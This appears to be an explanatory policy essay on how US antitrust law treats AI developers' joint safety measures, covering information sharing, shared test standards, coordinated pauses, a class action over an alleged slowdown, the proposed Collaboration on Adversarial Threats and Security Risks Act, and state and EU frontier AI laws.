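Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal per se, which means a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed. They judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm to it.

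Courts may not count safety as a benefit to competition when they judge an agreement between rivals. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense, ruling that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all. So even under the rule of reason, a pause that prevented a disaster might be hard to defend.

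The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can enforce antitrust law. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

### Three agreements

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines which kinds of cooperation between AI developers are legally risky. The risk depends mainly on whether the developers give up any freedom to compete.

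Suppose Anthropic discovers a prompt that makes its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and warns OpenAI, whose model has the same weakness. Neither company has promised to sell less or delay a release. Felstead thinks most cooperation of this sort would probably survive the rule of reason. It becomes legally riskier if the companies also exchange release dates or pricing plans, which they could use to avoid competing.

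In practice, company lawyers stop such exchanges much earlier. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, but had not discussed how to counter it "given existing antitrust concerns". The article recommends an exemption that its writers helped develop, and it admits that rivalry also discourages cooperation.

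A common test standard is also fairly safe under antitrust law. If five developers agree on how to measure whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons, buyers can compare the results and each developer can still release what it likes. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to many joint research projects and to organizations that set standards. The danger is that a standard could shut out competitors, and another of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

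A standard becomes much riskier under antitrust law if developers also promise to stop when a model fails. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer separately hires the same outside auditor and agrees to pause certain work if any developer's model fails a test. One company's bad result would then halt another company's research, which looks like a limit on output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason, but a court might not agree.

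A cap on the pace of training carries the most legal risk of the three. If five developers promise to limit their computing power to a set amount, or to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, they are agreeing to limit development. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would find a direct pausing agreement illegal per se. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement once a court has classified it as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict competition.

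AI companies would have some room to argue against applying the per se rule, because courts have occasionally relaxed it for unfamiliar arrangements and for industries that can't offer a product without cooperating. Sports teams, for example, must agree on the rules of the game. But AI companies already sell their models without agreeing on how fast to develop them, so they would find it hard to claim that they need such an agreement.

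Developers could avoid the problem by slowing down without an agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep a common pace without a contract because each watches the other and would speed up if the other did. Courts generally don't treat this kind of mutual adjustment as a conspiracy. But real companies would probably have to talk to settle on a pace, and those talks could become evidence of an agreement.

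Developers face less antitrust risk if a law requires them to pause than if they agree to pause among themselves. Felstead notes that complying with such a requirement doesn't violate antitrust law. Developers can also lobby for one together, since American law generally protects joint appeals to the government even when the result would reduce competition.

### A lawsuit over the slowdown

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people with paid subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The four say the companies agreed to slow down together, largely on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal. In their view, this makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to any company slowing down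 by itself, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about the engineers. The plaintiffs will probably find it harder to prove that an agreement existed. Publicly supporting an idea doesn't commit a company to any particular action, and the companies kept releasing models quickly all fall. But an illegal agreement need not be written down, and the same-day endorsements at least give the plaintiffs somewhere to start looking for one.

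*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case. The decision was procedural and doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. The case is awkward for the companies because evidence that their slowdown had worked would help the plaintiffs.

### The proposed exemption

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Congress already had a broader proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The announcement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, but the bill would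 do much more.

The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) protects companies that share information or help each other with serious AI security risks. It also protects agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce those risks. These risks include AI help with biological weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates such dangers. A joint limit on recursive self-improvement could be protected.

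The companies would have to meet several conditions:

- Before a joint delay begins, they must tell the Justice Department in writing what the risk is and what they plan to restrict.
- If somebody sues, they must prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. Other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did.
- The Justice Department can ask a court to stop them if they fail to prove this, or if their agreement would probably increase security risks overall.

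The second condition is hard to meet. If the market leader joined a pause and its internal emails showed that executives also liked the idea of keeping their lead for longer, the company would have to convince a court that this had hardly mattered to the decision. But a group that passed this test would face few other limits. It would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notice confidential and couldn't stop a qualifying agreement merely because it was harming customers. Felstead had suggested a narrower exception, for pauses agreed through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

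The bill's supporters cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn each other about cyber threats. Just Security concedes that the 2015 law may not have changed much about what was legal, though it made companies far more certain about what they could do. The same is probably true of the new bill's protection for information sharing. The bill's protection for joint delays, however, has no counterpart in the 2015 law and would permit agreements that courts might now condemn without considering the reasons for them.

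The bill has made little progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists no activity since it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If S. 5105 doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

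In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Altman welcomes federal safety standards but says that OpenAI can act on safety without legislation or an exemption. He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as admitting outside evaluators, testing for longer or pausing a training run, as OpenAI did in August. But a developer that will wait only if its rivals also wait needs some assurance from them, and the law makes such assurances risky.

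Antitrust officials have mostly agreed with Altman. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work is already legal. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Guidance could quickly reassure companies that want to share threat information, but it wouldn't prevent customers from suing. Even if companies are assured that they may work together on safety, they may still not be allowed to agree on how fast to train their models.

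### Who gains from a common slowdown

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks telling the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also disputes METR's independence, saying it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Suspicion of the companies also comes from outside the political right. In the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse".

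The objection is partly about the cost of compliance. If every developer had to buy an audit for $5 million a year, Anthropic would spend roughly 0.01% of its annual revenue of about $35 billion. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend 25%, which may be more than its investors will tolerate. The Townhall column contrasts audits with liability, which grows with the harm a product can do and so burdens a small company less. Its historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

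A slowdown can also protect the leader's position even if nobody has to pay a fee. Suppose a smaller developer is six months behind the leader. If everyone works at half speed, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level. During that time, the leader can sign long contracts with customers who might otherwise have waited for a cheaper rival. This can happen without anyone lying about safety, and executives who sincerely fear AI may still find it easiest to believe in the precautions their own company can afford.

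Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a few powerful labs in one country would be setting limits for everyone. Responding to Amodei's essay, he wrote that a few companies with similar commercial interests must not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times. Gomez has commercial interests too, and Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues compared. Even so, companies left out of the negotiations would have little influence over an agreement that might determine whether they could compete.

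The main reply is that a common rule removes the penalty for caution. In the release-date game, a law that made both developers test would leave both better off even if it kept nobody out of the market. So a company's support for regulation doesn't prove that it wants to exclude competitors, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggests. A developer that follows Sacks's advice to slow down without permission still faces the penalty, because it can lose customers to one that doesn't slow down. Liability doesn't fully replace common rules either, because no developer could pay for a global catastrophe.

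The objection still stands, because the same rule can remove a dangerous pressure and also protect the companies that asked for it. Who gains depends on how the rule is designed. If it halves everybody's speed, the leader keeps its lead for twice as long. If it stops any model from passing a set level of capability until better safeguards exist, it holds back the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. A developer that proposes a limit it would reach first is therefore giving up more than one that asks all its competitors to slow down with it, though the leader could still come out ahead if only the richest companies could afford the safeguards.

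It also matters who chooses the auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a federal proposal for a government center to license them, which would make it harder for developers to pick a lenient one. Some in the industry objected to the burden. This suggests that AI companies don't all want regulation to protect themselves, though those that object may be the ones that expect it to hurt them.

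### Rules that already apply to everyone

New York, California and Illinois have already given large developers some common duties by law, and no developer needed an antitrust exemption to accept them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
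|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | For models with systemic risk: evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents |

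These laws mostly avoid the problem of fixed costs by exempting small companies. New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup with $20 million wouldn't have to comply. But a laboratory with rich investors and no revenue could build a very dangerous model and still be exempt.

The rules remove some of the advantage of being careless. In 2025, Google and xAI published safety reports weeks after releasing their models. California now requires a report by the time a new frontier model goes on sale, so developers can't legally save time by delaying it. They also can't gain by hiding a critical incident that a more honest rival would report. From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law won't be able to save money by skipping an outside audit.

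A developer will still be tempted to break the law if the fine is small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or about $1 billion for a company with $35 billion in sales. The state laws probably deter violations more through bad publicity than through fines.

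The state laws put much less pressure on developers to take their time. They don't set a minimum testing period or specify when a developer must stop training. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. California's law had been in force for more than a month when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and the law did not prevent the change. Fining companies for breaking their promises may encourage them to promise less.

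European law has more force, because the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. Felstead describes the law's duties to evaluate models and reduce risks as a way to raise the minimum standard for everyone at once. But a developer that tests for two weeks and one that tests for two months might both satisfy the law, and the faster one would still reach customers first. The law also has less influence on a foreign rival that doesn't sell in Europe.

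A law would remove the advantage of speed only if it set a common waiting period or let an authority block a release until the developer had shown the model was safe enough. Amodei's principles for legislation include both. Congress has been considering something milder. Lau and colleagues describe a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would override only state AI laws weaker than its own rules. It would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. That would show regulators how fast each company was automating its research, but it wouldn't stop one company from speeding up because another had.
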